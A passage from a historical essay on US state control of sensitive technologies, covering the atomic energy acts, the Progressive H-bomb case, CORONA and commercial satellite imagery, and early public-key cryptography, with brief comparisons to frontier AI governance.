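The Act made no exception for allies. Until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, the commission could not exchange information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy. It also could not supply fissile material to any foreign government. Britain had provided the MAUD estimate that persuaded Washington a bomb was feasible, and had sent scientists to Los Alamos. *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a reference article, describes a substantial rift between the American and British governments after the new controls denied information to Britain and Canada, which had contributed technology and people.

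A treaty or a later agreement could override the Act only if the Senate or both houses of Congress approved it. The wartime understandings between Roosevelt and Churchill had no such approval. In 1951 Congress allowed the president to share some information on refining uranium, building reactors and producing fissile material, but not on designing weapons. He first needed a written recommendation from the National Security Council.

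### Private reactors after 1954

By the early 1950s American companies were interested in selling nuclear electricity, but they needed secret information to design the reactors. President Eisenhower also wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries, a policy he announced to the United Nations in December 1953 as Atoms for Peace. Congress replaced the 1946 law in August 1954.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private firms own reactors under a system of construction permits and operating licences, with hearings and judicial review. But it kept all "special nuclear material", the new term for fissile material, in government ownership, so a utility could own a reactor but not the enriched uranium inside it.

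Information remained born classified, but the 1954 Act made the test for releasing it easier to meet. Under the 1946 Act, the commission could release data only if this would not adversely affect national security. The 1954 Act allowed release if it posed no "undue risk", so the commission could weigh a small danger against a benefit. The Act also required the commission to keep reviewing what it could declassify. The joint committee worked alongside industry to get reactor information released.

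In 1946 Congress had assumed that helping a country build reactors would also help it build bombs. The 1954 Act relied on safeguards to stop countries from using such help to make weapons. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* concludes that the United States thereby implicitly accepted a risk that some would do so anyway.

Reactor owners were also liable for accidents, and a serious one could have cost more than a utility was worth. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability. Private owners thus used government fuel, needed government licences and had a legal limit on their losses, so nuclear power was never an ordinary private market.

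The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission two jobs that could conflict. The commission was supposed to help a new industry grow while also setting and enforcing its safety rules, so a strict licensing decision could delay reactors the commission wanted built. Critics argued that no single body should both promote and regulate an industry, and in 1974 Congress split the commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety. The weapons work and the laboratories went to a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

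### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland and asked it to check the technical details. "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" described how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had taken everything from unclassified sources.

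Department officials decided that much of the article was Restricted Data. They offered to help rewrite those parts, but the editors refused. The government sued on 8 March and the next day obtained a temporary order against publication. It argued that information from public sources could become secret if combined in a way that would cause immediate and irreparable harm.

The editors replied that any diligent person could find the same facts and that a public debate on nuclear weapons needed them. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren rejected both arguments and found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. Bethe, whose own article the government had cut in 1950, supported the government with an affidavit. Warren did not think the article gave building instructions ("One does not build a hydrogen bomb in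 the basement"), but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a weapon sooner.

Warren reasoned that if he wrongly stopped the magazine, a later court could repair the damage to press freedom, but that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, which would be irreversible. He offered both sides mediation, then issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

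The argument is persuasive about how large the harm could be but barely addresses how likely it is. By Warren's own account, a country would still need a large, sophisticated industry and capable scientists. If a remote chance of catastrophe is enough, the government could win almost any case about a sufficiently dangerous technology. The Federation of American Scientists had urged a settlement partly because it expected similar disputes over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA.

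The injunction against the magazine didn't stop other people from looking for the same information. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* recounts that the department classified their letter and seven newspapers printed it anyway. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, described the bomb in a letter to another senator, and the *Madison Press Connection* published it in full in September.

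The Justice Department dropped its case against *The Progressive* the next day. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the department also dropped its case against a student newspaper in Berkeley. By then *The Progressive* had spent $150,000 on lawyers. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October, and Morland's article appeared in November. No higher court decided whether the government may make privately assembled information secret.

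The case showed that the law could apply to people who had never worked for the government or signed a secrecy agreement. It delayed publication for about six months, but only because the editors had shown the article to the government and then obeyed the court. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the question of whether the government leaked the secret itself by trying to suppress it. To some extent it did, because Warren's published findings called the article more accurate and detailed than anything already in print, so a foreign reader knew that Morland's research was worth repeating. After the secret was lost, the state still controlled fissile material, which a would-be bomb maker had to obtain.

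### The cost of the arsenal

The United States spent nearly $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons and related programmes from 1940 to 1996, in constant 1996 dollars, according to *Atomic Audit*, a four-year Brookings Institution study. Its editor, Stephen Schwartz (1998), describes this estimate as a minimum in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal*. Adding the expected future costs of dismantling weapons and managing waste raises the total to $5.8 trillion. *Nuclear Reckoning*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, puts the $5.5 trillion at roughly 29 per cent of all military spending in those years.

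Schwartz had previously lobbied on nuclear issues for Greenpeace, but his team worked from a formerly classified Pentagon database that tracked major defence programmes from 1962. The largest uncertainty is the nuclear share of the cost of forces that carried both nuclear and conventional weapons. The study put that share at 15 per cent, or $1.2 trillion since 1946. A share of 20 per cent would add $400 billion.

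About 86 per cent of the money paid for delivering weapons, defending against them, and targeting and controlling the arsenal, rather than for the explosives. Producing plutonium, enriched uranium and other materials cost $165.5 billion from 1948 to 1996. In 1953 alone the government committed almost as much to these materials as it had spent on the Manhattan Project. By 1964 it had so much highly enriched uranium that it stopped making more.

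Schwartz attributes part of the clean-up bill to officials who put production first and could cut corners under strict secrecy. He expects the clean-up to cost about as much as making the weapons did.

The joint committee's powers did not produce a full account of the programme. Schwartz found that the government had never tracked all its nuclear weapons costs. In more than half a century, he says, Congress never held a hearing, debate or vote on the programme's overall cost, scale, pace or implications.

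## Satellite reconnaissance: CORONA, the NRO and commercial imagery

Congress knew that it was paying for nuclear weapons, but for three decades most of its members did not know of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency that buys and operates the country's spy satellites. In a book of historical photographs, the NRO (2024) writes that officials treated saying the agency's name outside secure rooms as a crime.

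The NRO grew out of CORONA, the film-dropping satellite programme whose boldness Buchanan admires, which took its pictures between 1960 and 1972.

### A crash programme inside a cancelled one

In the mid-1950s the United States had very little reliable information about Soviet missiles. The CIA's U-2 spy plane took excellent pictures from high above Soviet territory, but officials expected Soviet defences to be able to counter it by about 1959. The Air Force had been studying satellites with its consulting organisation, the Rand Corporation, since 1946, and in October 1956 it formally made Lockheed the main contractor for a reconnaissance satellite project called WS-117L.

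By then WS-117L included several payloads. One would intercept radio signals, another would scan its photographs on board and transmit them to the ground, and a third would send the exposed film home in a capsule. James Killian, the president of MIT, and Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, advised President Eisenhower on intelligence. According to the NRO's *CORONA*, they doubted that existing technology could transmit enough pictures, or sharp enough ones, and they thought the whole project was moving too slowly.

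After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the two men pressed for something quicker. That December they met at the White House with the Air Force general in charge of WS-117L, a presidential aide and Richard Bissell, who had managed the U-2 for the CIA. The group agreed to make the film capsule a separate crash programme. This design was clumsier because the satellite became useless once its film ran out, and nobody could see the pictures until the capsule was recovered. But it avoided the hardest technical problem. The Air Force kept working on the transmitting satellite, later called Samos, so the government again had competing approaches to the same goal.

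The NRO dates Eisenhower's approval of CORONA to 7 February 1958. The CIA's *Corona Program History Volume II Governmental Activities* (1976), a more detailed account written as a top-secret internal record, puts the formal approval on 16 April. Bissell sent a project outline to the White House that day, and a general telephoned to confirm the approval. By then Bissell and his Air Force partner had spent three days with Lockheed's representatives at the Flamingo Motel in San Mateo, California, settling the schedule, the launch site and the method of recovery. The outline called for twelve launches, with CORONA working by June 1959 and finished by the spring of 1960, when something better would replace it.

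### A small office with borrowed rockets

Bissell ran CORONA with Brigadier General Osmond Ritland of the Air Force, his former deputy on the U-2. The CIA took charge of the camera, secret purchasing, cover and security. The Air Force's missile division supervised the vehicle and handled launch, tracking and recovery, with help from the Navy. The Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had general technical supervision of the vehicle.

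Private companies built CORONA's hardware. Douglas supplied the Thor rocket and Lockheed the Agena, an upper stage that carried the camera into orbit. General Electric made the capsule, and Eastman Kodak made and processed the film. Itek supplied the camera and subcontracted much of its manufacture to Fairchild. Itek was only a few months old and had grown out of an Air Force-funded laboratory at Boston University.

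The CIA's historians admit that this organisation followed no coordinated plan. In the early years the agency gave CORONA no unit of its own, and the people who supported it also had other duties. In 1962 the agency's one full-time CORONA manager was an Air Force lieutenant colonel, Charles Murphy, stationed at Lockheed's plant in Palo Alto. Bissell controlled the programme mainly through monthly meetings with the suppliers, as he had with the U-2.

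CORONA's programme office was about as small as such an office can be, which the programme's admirers tend to stress. It could be small because the Air Force had already developed the Thor missile and had launch ranges, tracking stations and aircrews. Bissell's outline did not estimate the cost of launching and tracking, since other budgets covered it. Groves had to build his towns and factories from nothing, while Bissell borrowed most of what he needed and added a camera and a capsule.

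The CIA could also spend money with unusual freedom. Under the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949, its director can account for confidential spending by signing a certificate, without vouchers showing outside auditors who received the money. Director Allen Dulles drew CORONA's first funds from the agency's contingency reserve. On 29 April 1958, Lockheed accepted a contract that a government contracting officer had signed under an alias. The parties backdated the start of work to 15 March, the day an open Air Force contract had ended.

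Officials still checked the project's secret spending. Dulles told the CIA's audit staff to be ready to examine its accounts, Air Force auditors with clearances reviewed the contractors' books, and the Bureau of the Budget questioned the rising cost estimates. But the arrangement removed open bidding and a public budget line, the usual ways outsiders learn that a project exists.

Bissell still depended on other agencies. He had assumed that the rockets were already paid for, but the White House required the CIA and ARPA to pay for all the hardware. When costs overran that autumn, ARPA proposed cutting four of the twelve flights. Dulles asked for a meeting, though he conceded that the Defense Department was paying for most of the programme. Bissell recorded that he would never again take responsibility for a major programme "without having a reasonable degree of control over its funding".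 The White House eventually approved eight extra flights because Samos was late.

The total cost is harder to establish than the Manhattan Project's because the CIA blacked out the cost figures in the history it released in 2004.

### Discoverer, the public face

The government could not hide rocket launches from the California coast, so CORONA needed a cover programme, a public project to disguise the secret one. Because journalists had linked WS-117L to spying soon after Sputnik, the government publicly cancelled the film-capsule part of the project in February 1958 and restarted it in secret under Bissell. The Air Force presented the launches as Discoverer, a series of engineering tests that would also recover living specimens to prepare for human space flight.

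CORONA's cover story added to the programme's costs because General Electric had to build capsules for biological experiments whose main purpose was to make the story believable. Design changes raised the capsules' price, and the Bureau of the Budget asked why it should pay for them. When ARPA looked for savings late in 1958, it proposed dropping two of the three biological flights.

Secrecy inside the government was a daily nuisance. At first Bissell had to approve every new clearance himself. By 1959 so many of his staff lacked a CORONA clearance that managers held some meetings twice, once for everybody and once for those who knew about the programme, and wrote separate minutes. Compartmentation was on a far smaller scale than at Oak Ridge. CORONA's secret was mostly its purpose, which an engineer building a satellite camera would almost certainly guess.

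Discoverer's cover still weakened. The CIA's historians describe the security of the Air Force office behind the programme as "corroded" by March 1964. By then the office no longer needed its cover story, because a Pentagon directive had made every military satellite operation secret.

### Twelve failures and the first film

The first CORONA launch attempt was on 28 February 1959. Twelve missions in a row failed, some because of the rocket, some because of the satellite and some during recovery. According to the CIA's contract records, two of the first twelve capsules the agency ordered went up on diagnostic flights without film, and only one of the other ten brought any film back.

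Almost every component was new. General Electric made the capsule's heat shield part of its structure to save weight, and early in development it rejected two shields for every one it accepted. The company's original price proved far too low. Nobody had operated a panoramic camera in orbit, so Itek had to build a laboratory to simulate the conditions, and it delivered late and over budget. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* describes how a faulty horizon sensor left one spacecraft pointing the wrong way when it separated from its booster. Engineers also suspected that the hot-gas rockets meant to steady the capsule by spinning it were making it tumble, so Lockheed replaced them with a cold-gas system.

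Discoverer XIII, the first flight with that change, lifted off on 10 August 1960. Its capsule carried no film but came back undamaged, the first object anyone had recovered from orbit. The next satellite went up with a camera on 18 August, and an Air Force plane caught its capsule in mid-air the following day. The capsule contained 3,000 feet of film showing 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory. The NRO rates this mission above the whole U-2 programme up to that date.

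That comparison is fair for the area covered but misleading about detail. The first CORONA pictures had a ground resolution of about 40 feet, so objects closer together than that would blur into one. (The NRO's archived fact sheet, *Welcome to the National Reconnaissance Office*, says 25 feet.) Bissell's outline had promised 20 feet, at which he expected analysts to pick out missile sites under construction, and the U-2 captured much finer detail because it flew so much lower. But a plane photographs only a strip of country near its route, and American estimates of Soviet missiles were so uncertain largely because most of the country had never been photographed. Even coarse pictures of a large area therefore helped a great deal. Over the next few years CORONA showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer strategic missiles than American officials had feared, and the supposed "missile gap" disappeared.

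CORONA's sponsors put up with eighteen months of failure partly because the alternatives kept getting worse. In April 1960 the CIA's own planners thought an arms agreement might let the agency leave the programme by the end of 1961. Two weeks later, on 1 May, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Gary Powers. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then wrecked a summit meeting in Paris. Hopes of an agreement faded just when Washington most wanted to see what weapons he had, and Samos was still behind schedule.

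A failed CORONA flight also did little harm beyond its financial cost. It left no captured pilot, and the public saw only what looked like the normal troubles of a test series. The few officials who knew the truth, including Eisenhower, had started the programme and did not have to defend it at an open hearing. The failures had different causes, so engineers could fix one and get further the next time.

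Official patience with CORONA was limited: ARPA had tried to cut the programme before the first launch, and by the summer of 1960 its managers badly needed a success. Nor does patience explain why CORONA worked, since Samos also had time and high-level backing but never produced useful pictures. Anyone who cites CORONA as proof that a state should tolerate repeated failure ought to count Samos too. A rocket that falls into the Pacific harms nobody, so they should also ask what harm a failure in frontier AI could do.

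### A stopgap that lasted twelve years

Failures continued after the first success. Of the next ten satellites, which flew between October 1960 and November 1961, only five returned their film. In 1962 all seventeen satellites with a new pair of stereo cameras reached orbit, and crews recovered fourteen capsules. But in 1963 nine of sixteen launches failed because of the Thor or the Agena. That count includes two related systems, ARGON for mapping and LANYARD for sharper pictures. The CIA's history says that quality control "seemed to have disappeared". The programme did not achieve six perfect missions in a row until the summer of 1964.

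Later cameras improved the resolution to about five to seven feet, and from 1963 each satellite carried two capsules, so that one launch could return film twice. CORONA had been due to close since 1960, but the government kept extending it because its replacements were always late. The last of 145 launches took place on 25 May 1972. The programme recovered 165 capsules, holding more than 800,000 pictures on 2.1 million feet of film. Each frame typically covered a strip 10 miles by 120 miles.

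### Four agreements and a feud

CORONA's success gave the CIA and the Air Force a reason to fight over it. The main contract described technical direction as "the joint responsibility of several agencies", a phrase each side could later interpret as it liked. The vague division of work caused little difficulty while Bissell and Ritland, who were old colleagues, ran the programme. But Ritland moved on, and Bissell left the CIA after the Bay of Pigs, the agency's failed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

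In September 1961 the CIA and the Defense Department secretly agreed to put all reconnaissance from aircraft and satellites under one National Reconnaissance Program. A small covert staff, the NRO, would manage it. The under secretary of the Air Force and Bissell were to direct it together, and an interagency intelligence board would decide what to photograph. A second agreement, in May 1962, gave the NRO a single director, appointed by the secretary of defense with the CIA director's consent. The job went to the Air Force under secretary, Joseph Charyk. He organised the work into Program A, under the Air Force, and Program B, under the CIA.

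A third agreement in March 1963 gave the Air Force what the CIA's historians call "virtual control" of the agency's reconnaissance programmes. A month later, the Defense Department took over the budget, and Congress would no longer appropriate reconnaissance funds directly to the CIA. The historians treat the budget transfer as the decisive change, and Bissell's 1958 complaint suggests why.

After the failures of 1963, the NRO's new director, Brockway McMillan, asked the CIA to hand over CORONA, arguing that he could not be responsible for the missions unless he controlled every part of them. John McCone, who now led the CIA, refused. His science chief, Albert Wheelon, pointed out that most failures had come from the Air Force's rockets and upper stages, and recommended a stronger CIA office for the camera and capsule.

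The quarrel reached the contractors in August 1964. Without the CIA's agreement, McMillan told them that the Aerospace Corporation, which worked for the Air Force, would take over the direction of CORONA's engineering from Lockheed. Lockheed was offered a lesser contract with the Air Force. It knew that its two customers were fighting, so it declined to sign and kept doing the work. In September McCone and the deputy secretary of defense froze all contracting changes until they could settle who was in charge.

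Reaching an agreement took almost another year. Concluded in August 1965, it placed the NRO under a committee on which the deputy secretary of defense, the director of central intelligence and the president's science adviser each had one vote. The CIA kept responsibility for CORONA's cameras and gained it for the camera on the next wide-area satellite. Officials at the White House and the Pentagon had decided they did not want a purely military programme. Even after the agreement, slow approval of a management plan helped delay an improved CORONA camera from January to July 1967, and technical problems then delayed its first flight until September.

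Nearly all these details come from the CIA's side, and its historians unsurprisingly conclude that the CIA was right about the rockets. McMillan's argument had some merit, because he was responsible for missions whose most important component he did not control. The feud also had some benefits. Each side had an incentive to expose the other's failures, and a panel that Wheelon convened in late 1963 to examine the photographs found faults whose correction helped later systems. The precedent is awkward for anyone proposing a single secret AI programme, because creating one office did not establish a unified chain of command. Two agencies that both wanted the product kept competing inside the office, and no outsider could settle their disputes.

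### What secrecy cost the NRO

The NRO stayed secret for thirty-one years, until the Defense Department declassified its name in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The NRO's official study of its origins presents this as the first formal recognition that the office existed. CORONA became public in February 1995. According to Ruffner's *CORONA* (1995), President Clinton ordered the release of the early satellite pictures within eighteen months. Vice-President Al Gore had pressed for the release because he wanted the pictures for environmental research. The originals went to the National Archives.

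Later in 1995 investigators found that NRO programmes had been holding unspent appropriations, which eventually came to several billion dollars. The director of central intelligence dismissed the NRO's two most senior officials in 1996. No one had stolen the money. Satellite programmes need reserves because a launch can fail or slip by a year, but separate programmes had built up their own in secret. Compartmentation, which was designed to limit what spies could learn, had also kept Congress and the intelligence chiefs from getting a clear view of the total.

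The other costly episode was the Future Imagery Architecture, a plan for the next generation of satellites. In 1999 the NRO gave the contract to Boeing instead of Lockheed, which had worked on its photographic satellites since CORONA. Boeing had less experience with such satellites and had bid low. After years of delay and billions of dollars in overruns, the government cancelled the photographic half in 2005 and returned to Lockheed.

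Secrecy meant that fewer people could challenge the Future Imagery Architecture's estimate early, but it does not fully explain the programme's problems. Open defence programmes also suffer from low bids and optimistic schedules, and CORONA was at least as secret, with contractors' estimates that were just as bad. A more important difference seems to be that CORONA's engineers could launch, fail and launch again within weeks. The Future Imagery Architecture's photographic satellites never flew, so problems accumulated on the ground, in a contract too big to cancel easily.

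### Pictures for sale

While the NRO was emerging from secrecy, Congress was allowing private companies to do some of the agency's work. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 let the secretary of commerce license private imaging satellites if their owners operated them in a way that preserved national security. French and Russian organisations were already selling satellite images, so keeping American firms out of the market would have protected fewer secrets every year.

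A presidential directive of March 1994 required companies, as a condition of their licences, to keep records of what their satellites photographed. The government could also order them to limit what they collected or distributed when national security, international obligations or foreign policy required it, a power that became known as shutter control. Because this power depends on the licence, it applies only to American companies and cannot stop a foreign satellite from photographing the same place.

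In September 1999, less than five years after the government declassified CORONA, its first spy satellite programme, the company Space Imaging launched IKONOS. The new satellite could distinguish objects about a metre across, which CORONA's best cameras could not, and anyone who could pay could order its pictures.

The first serious test came with the war in Afghanistan in October 2001. The government's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to IKONOS pictures of the country for about two months instead of invoking shutter control. This kept the pictures from newspapers, aid groups and the Taliban. News organisations could have challenged a government ban on much the same grounds as *The Progressive* did in 1979, whereas an exclusive sale broke no law and censored nobody. The deal also left Space Imaging better off, so the company had no reason to object. But the method depended on hardly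 anyone else selling such sharp pictures. With several competing constellations in orbit, the government would have to buy out all of them, including the foreign ones.

The US government gained more lasting influence through regular purchases. It became an anchor customer for satellite imagery, meaning a buyer whose large, dependable orders let a private industry exist. In 2010 it signed the EnhancedView contracts, worth about $7.3 billion over ten years, with DigitalGlobe and GeoEye. Two years later, budget cuts threatened GeoEye's share and led the two companies to agree to merge into a single supplier, although the government had not ordered a merger.

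In 2022 the NRO divided its next round of imagery contracts among more companies, signing ten-year agreements with BlackSky, Planet Labs and Maxar (DigitalGlobe's successor, now called Vantor). The NRO, which had once designed a camera around a particular Soviet target, was now also buying images that companies had planned partly for other customers. It continued to run its own satellites for what the market could not supply.

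Commercial imagery is the satellite arrangement most like frontier AI because private firms own the equipment, but imaging companies have depended on government orders far more than AI companies do.

### Cutting off customers

In March 2025, during a dispute with Kyiv, the Trump administration suspended Ukraine's access to a Maxar-run service through which the US government shares commercial imagery it has bought. Access resumed within days, after talks between the two governments. Washington again had no need for shutter control, because it was the paying customer and Ukraine had been using an American account. Kyiv could still try to buy images directly or turn to European suppliers, but an army that plans around one feed can't replace it quickly.

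A larger restriction followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Planet Labs, which operates more than 200 satellites, first delayed the release of new pictures of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. The following week it extended the restriction to all of Iran and nearby allied bases, and lengthened the delay to two weeks. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* quotes the company as insisting that "It is Planet's decision", made after consulting experts inside and outside government. Vantor also limited who could order or buy pictures of parts of the region, under its own standing policy.

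In April Planet went further and indefinitely withheld pictures of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone taken since 9 March. This time it said it was complying with a government request, which it believed had gone to all satellite imagery providers. Vantor denied that the government had contacted it, according to a Reuters report in The Spokesman-Review, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. Planet promised to release pictures case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest.

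A request leaves less of a record than an order because the government doesn't have to invoke a legal power, publish its reasons or defend them before a judge. The company can also describe the outcome as its own choice. Planet might have found it hard to refuse, because the US government is among its largest customers. But it may well have agreed with the request. It had imposed the earlier delays without being asked, saying that it wanted to stop adversaries using its pictures against allied troops and civilians. Some space specialists also thought Iran might be obtaining commercial images through other countries. The episode is therefore clearer evidence of cooperation between a supplier and a major customer than of coercion.

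Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space-security non-profit, thought the public would lose more than Iran would. In Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'* she recalled that Planet's pictures had helped establish the damage from a strike on an Iranian school early in the war, when accounts were confused. She believed that no company had restricted imagery of so large a region before. Her argument is strongest if Iran could get similar pictures elsewhere, because the restriction would then have mainly kept information from journalists, relief workers and American voters.

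Planet's restriction had no fixed end date, and the company expected it to last as long as the conflict. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (5 July 2026) reported that Planet was restoring its imagery of the Middle East.

Other governments have begun to buy satellite capacity as well as images. In 2026 the German interior ministry contracted for exclusive use of dedicated satellite capacity, and Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract for Exclusive Access to Dedicated Satellite* (2026) says the data will be stored on European servers. This gives German agencies priority in using the cameras and keeps the archive accessible to them. It would not by itself remove a satellite from American jurisdiction, because a company with an American licence must obey its terms wherever it stores the images.

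## Cryptology: the NSA and the rise of public cryptography

The United States government dominated cryptology for decades after the Second World War, but it lost most of its control over the field between 1976 and 2000. It had no scarce material to secure and no launches to license. A company that wants to sell satellite pictures needs a satellite, a rocket and a government licence, whereas inventing a cipher takes mathematics and perhaps a computer, and using one takes only a copy of the software.

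Cryptography is the making of codes, and cryptanalysis is the breaking of them. A cipher scrambles a message according to a key, usually a long number, and anyone with the right key can unscramble it. Codebreakers try to read the message without being given the key, either by testing keys until one works or by finding a flaw in the cipher.

Breaking a code is useful only while the other side doesn't know about it. In 1927 British ministers read Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government switched to one-time pads, which nobody can break if each page of key is random and never reused. Britain could no longer read the telegrams. In the 1940s American codebreakers read some Soviet cables because a Soviet printer had duplicated some pages of key. The cables helped to identify Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall as spies at Los Alamos. Prosecutors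 kept the cables out of court and convicted Fuchs on his confession. Hall did not confess and was never charged.

By then the Soviet government knew about the codebreaking from an informer inside the American service, but the US government kept it secret from the public until 1995.

Code makers need some openness, because people have little reason to trust a cipher until capable outsiders have tried and failed to break it. A government agency that both makes and breaks codes has a conflict of interest, because when it finds a flaw in a widely used cipher, it can either warn the users or secretly read their messages.

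### A secret agency and its computers

President Truman gave both jobs to the National Security Agency (NSA), which he created with a secret memorandum on 24 October 1952, without an act of Congress. People in Washington joked that its initials stood for "No Such Agency". It replaced an earlier joint agency that had failed to make the Army, Navy and Air Force codebreakers work together. The NSA belonged to the Defense Department but served the whole government.

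Codebreaking requires a vast amount of repetitive calculation, so codebreakers were among the first customers for electronic computers. In 1946, Navy cryptologists who wanted to keep their wartime team together helped found a private company, Engineering Research Associates, in St Paul, Minnesota, and the Navy gave it contracts. In December 1950 the company delivered Atlas, one of the first American computers to store its program in memory, and it soon offered a version for general sale.

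The NSA paid for a codebreaking unit attached to Stretch, a fast computer that IBM had developed for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. IBM delivered the combined machine, called Harvest, in 1962. Harvest could search millions of messages for thousands of keywords in a few hours, and the agency used it until 1976. Stretch disappointed IBM commercially, but the company reused much of its engineering in the business computers it sold in the 1960s.

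Project Lightning, which began in 1957, funded research rather than a machine. The NSA spent about $25 million over five years with IBM, RCA, Sperry Rand and several universities, hoping for circuits about a thousand times faster than existing ones. The researchers fell short of that speed, but they published much of what they learned.

The NSA was a demanding early buyer of computers and accepted risks few businesses would have taken. The weapons laboratories and the Air Force were also important early customers, and banks and insurers soon bought far more. By the 1970s universities had good computers of their own, which academics could use to study ciphers.

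### The same discovery twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, for example by courier. Armies could manage this, but it was impractical for a large network of strangers. A network of 1,000 users would need 499,500 keys if each pair had its own.

James Ellis, an engineer at the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, thought of a way around this in 1969. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, a newsletter article, traces his idea to a secret wartime paper from Bell Labs about hiding speech under noise. In that scheme, the person receiving the call would add the noise and later subtract it, so the caller needed no key. Ellis argued in an internal report of January 1970 that a cipher could work in the same way, but he had no mathematical method for doing it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in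 November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea in "New Directions in Cryptography", along with a method for agreeing on a secret key over a public channel. Ralph Merkle, then a student, had worked on the problem independently and contributed to the approach.

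In a small example of the method, Alice and Bob openly agree on the numbers 13 and 2. Alice secretly picks 4, calculates 2⁴ = 16, divides by 13 and sends Bob the remainder, 3. Bob secretly picks 5, calculates 2⁵ = 32, divides by 13 and sends Alice the remainder, 6. Alice then calculates 6⁴ = 1,296, which leaves 9 when divided by 13. Bob calculates 3⁵ = 243, which also leaves 9. They now share the number 9, which neither of them sent.

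An eavesdropper sees 13, 2, 3 and 6, and can find Alice's secret by trying every power because the numbers are so small. Real users choose a starting number hundreds of digits long. Their computers can still work out the powers and remainders in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to reverse the calculation in a reasonable time.

In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT announced RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Suppose Bob multiplies the primes 3 and 11 and publishes the result, 33, together with the number 3. To send him the message 4, Alice calculates 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. Bob raises 31 to the power of 7, his private key, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. He calculated the 7 from the factors of 33, so anyone who can factor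 33 can calculate it too.

RSA also lets people sign documents. If Bob applies his private key to a message, anyone can check the result with his public key, but only he could have produced it.

Cocks's 1973 method was nearly the same as RSA, and Williamson's matched the Diffie-Hellman exchange. GCHQ therefore had a working method only two to four years before the universities. It did not claim the discovery or begin to release the old papers until December 1997, a month after Ellis died. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

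Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, points out that the British team had not seen its discovery as a way to distribute keys and had not thought of digital signatures. He attributes this to the team's military setting, because people securing a military network don't face the problems of businesses dealing with strangers. Because the work was secret, GCHQ could not get suggestions from the people who most needed the invention.

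### Trying to stop publication

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, that publishing or presenting work on cryptography might break arms export laws. Hellman and his students were due to speak at an IEEE conference that October. Stanford's lawyers said they would defend Hellman but were less sure they could protect the students, so he read the students' papers while they stood beside him. At MIT, Rivest's group stopped mailing its paper to the thousands of people who had asked for it, then resumed that December.

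The NSA said that Meyer had acted on his own, and a Senate inquiry agreed. The letter delayed the researchers by a few months and brought their work a great deal of publicity.

Officials had firmer legal ground with patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order inventors to keep a patent application secret even if the government contributed nothing to the invention. In the spring of 1978 it imposed such orders on George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device, and on a group in Seattle that had invented a voice scrambler for radios. Both went to the press, and the government withdrew the orders within months. A secrecy order can work well on a military contractor that wants more government business, but an academic has less to lose by complaining and can publish without applying for a patent.

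The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion. In an unusual public speech in January 1979, he argued that open research could help foreign governments protect their messages and attack American ones. Inman had considered asking for legal powers over cryptography like those the government had over nuclear data. In 1981, a study group of academics, with NSA participation, instead recommended that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. Davida was the only member to dissent.

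Some authors took part, and the agency objected to few papers, but the arrangement depended entirely on goodwill. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Merkle on new ciphers. A reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer programmer and civil-liberties campaigner, who posted it on the internet.

The NSA did not gain more control over academics by offering them money. In 1980 the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of cryptographic research, told Adleman that the NSA wanted to finance part of his work. He refused because he feared restrictions on publishing, and the foundation eventually funded the work itself.

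### The Data Encryption Standard

The NSA had more success when it shaped a product that companies needed. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM submitted one, and the bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it. The result became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and banks around the world adopted it.

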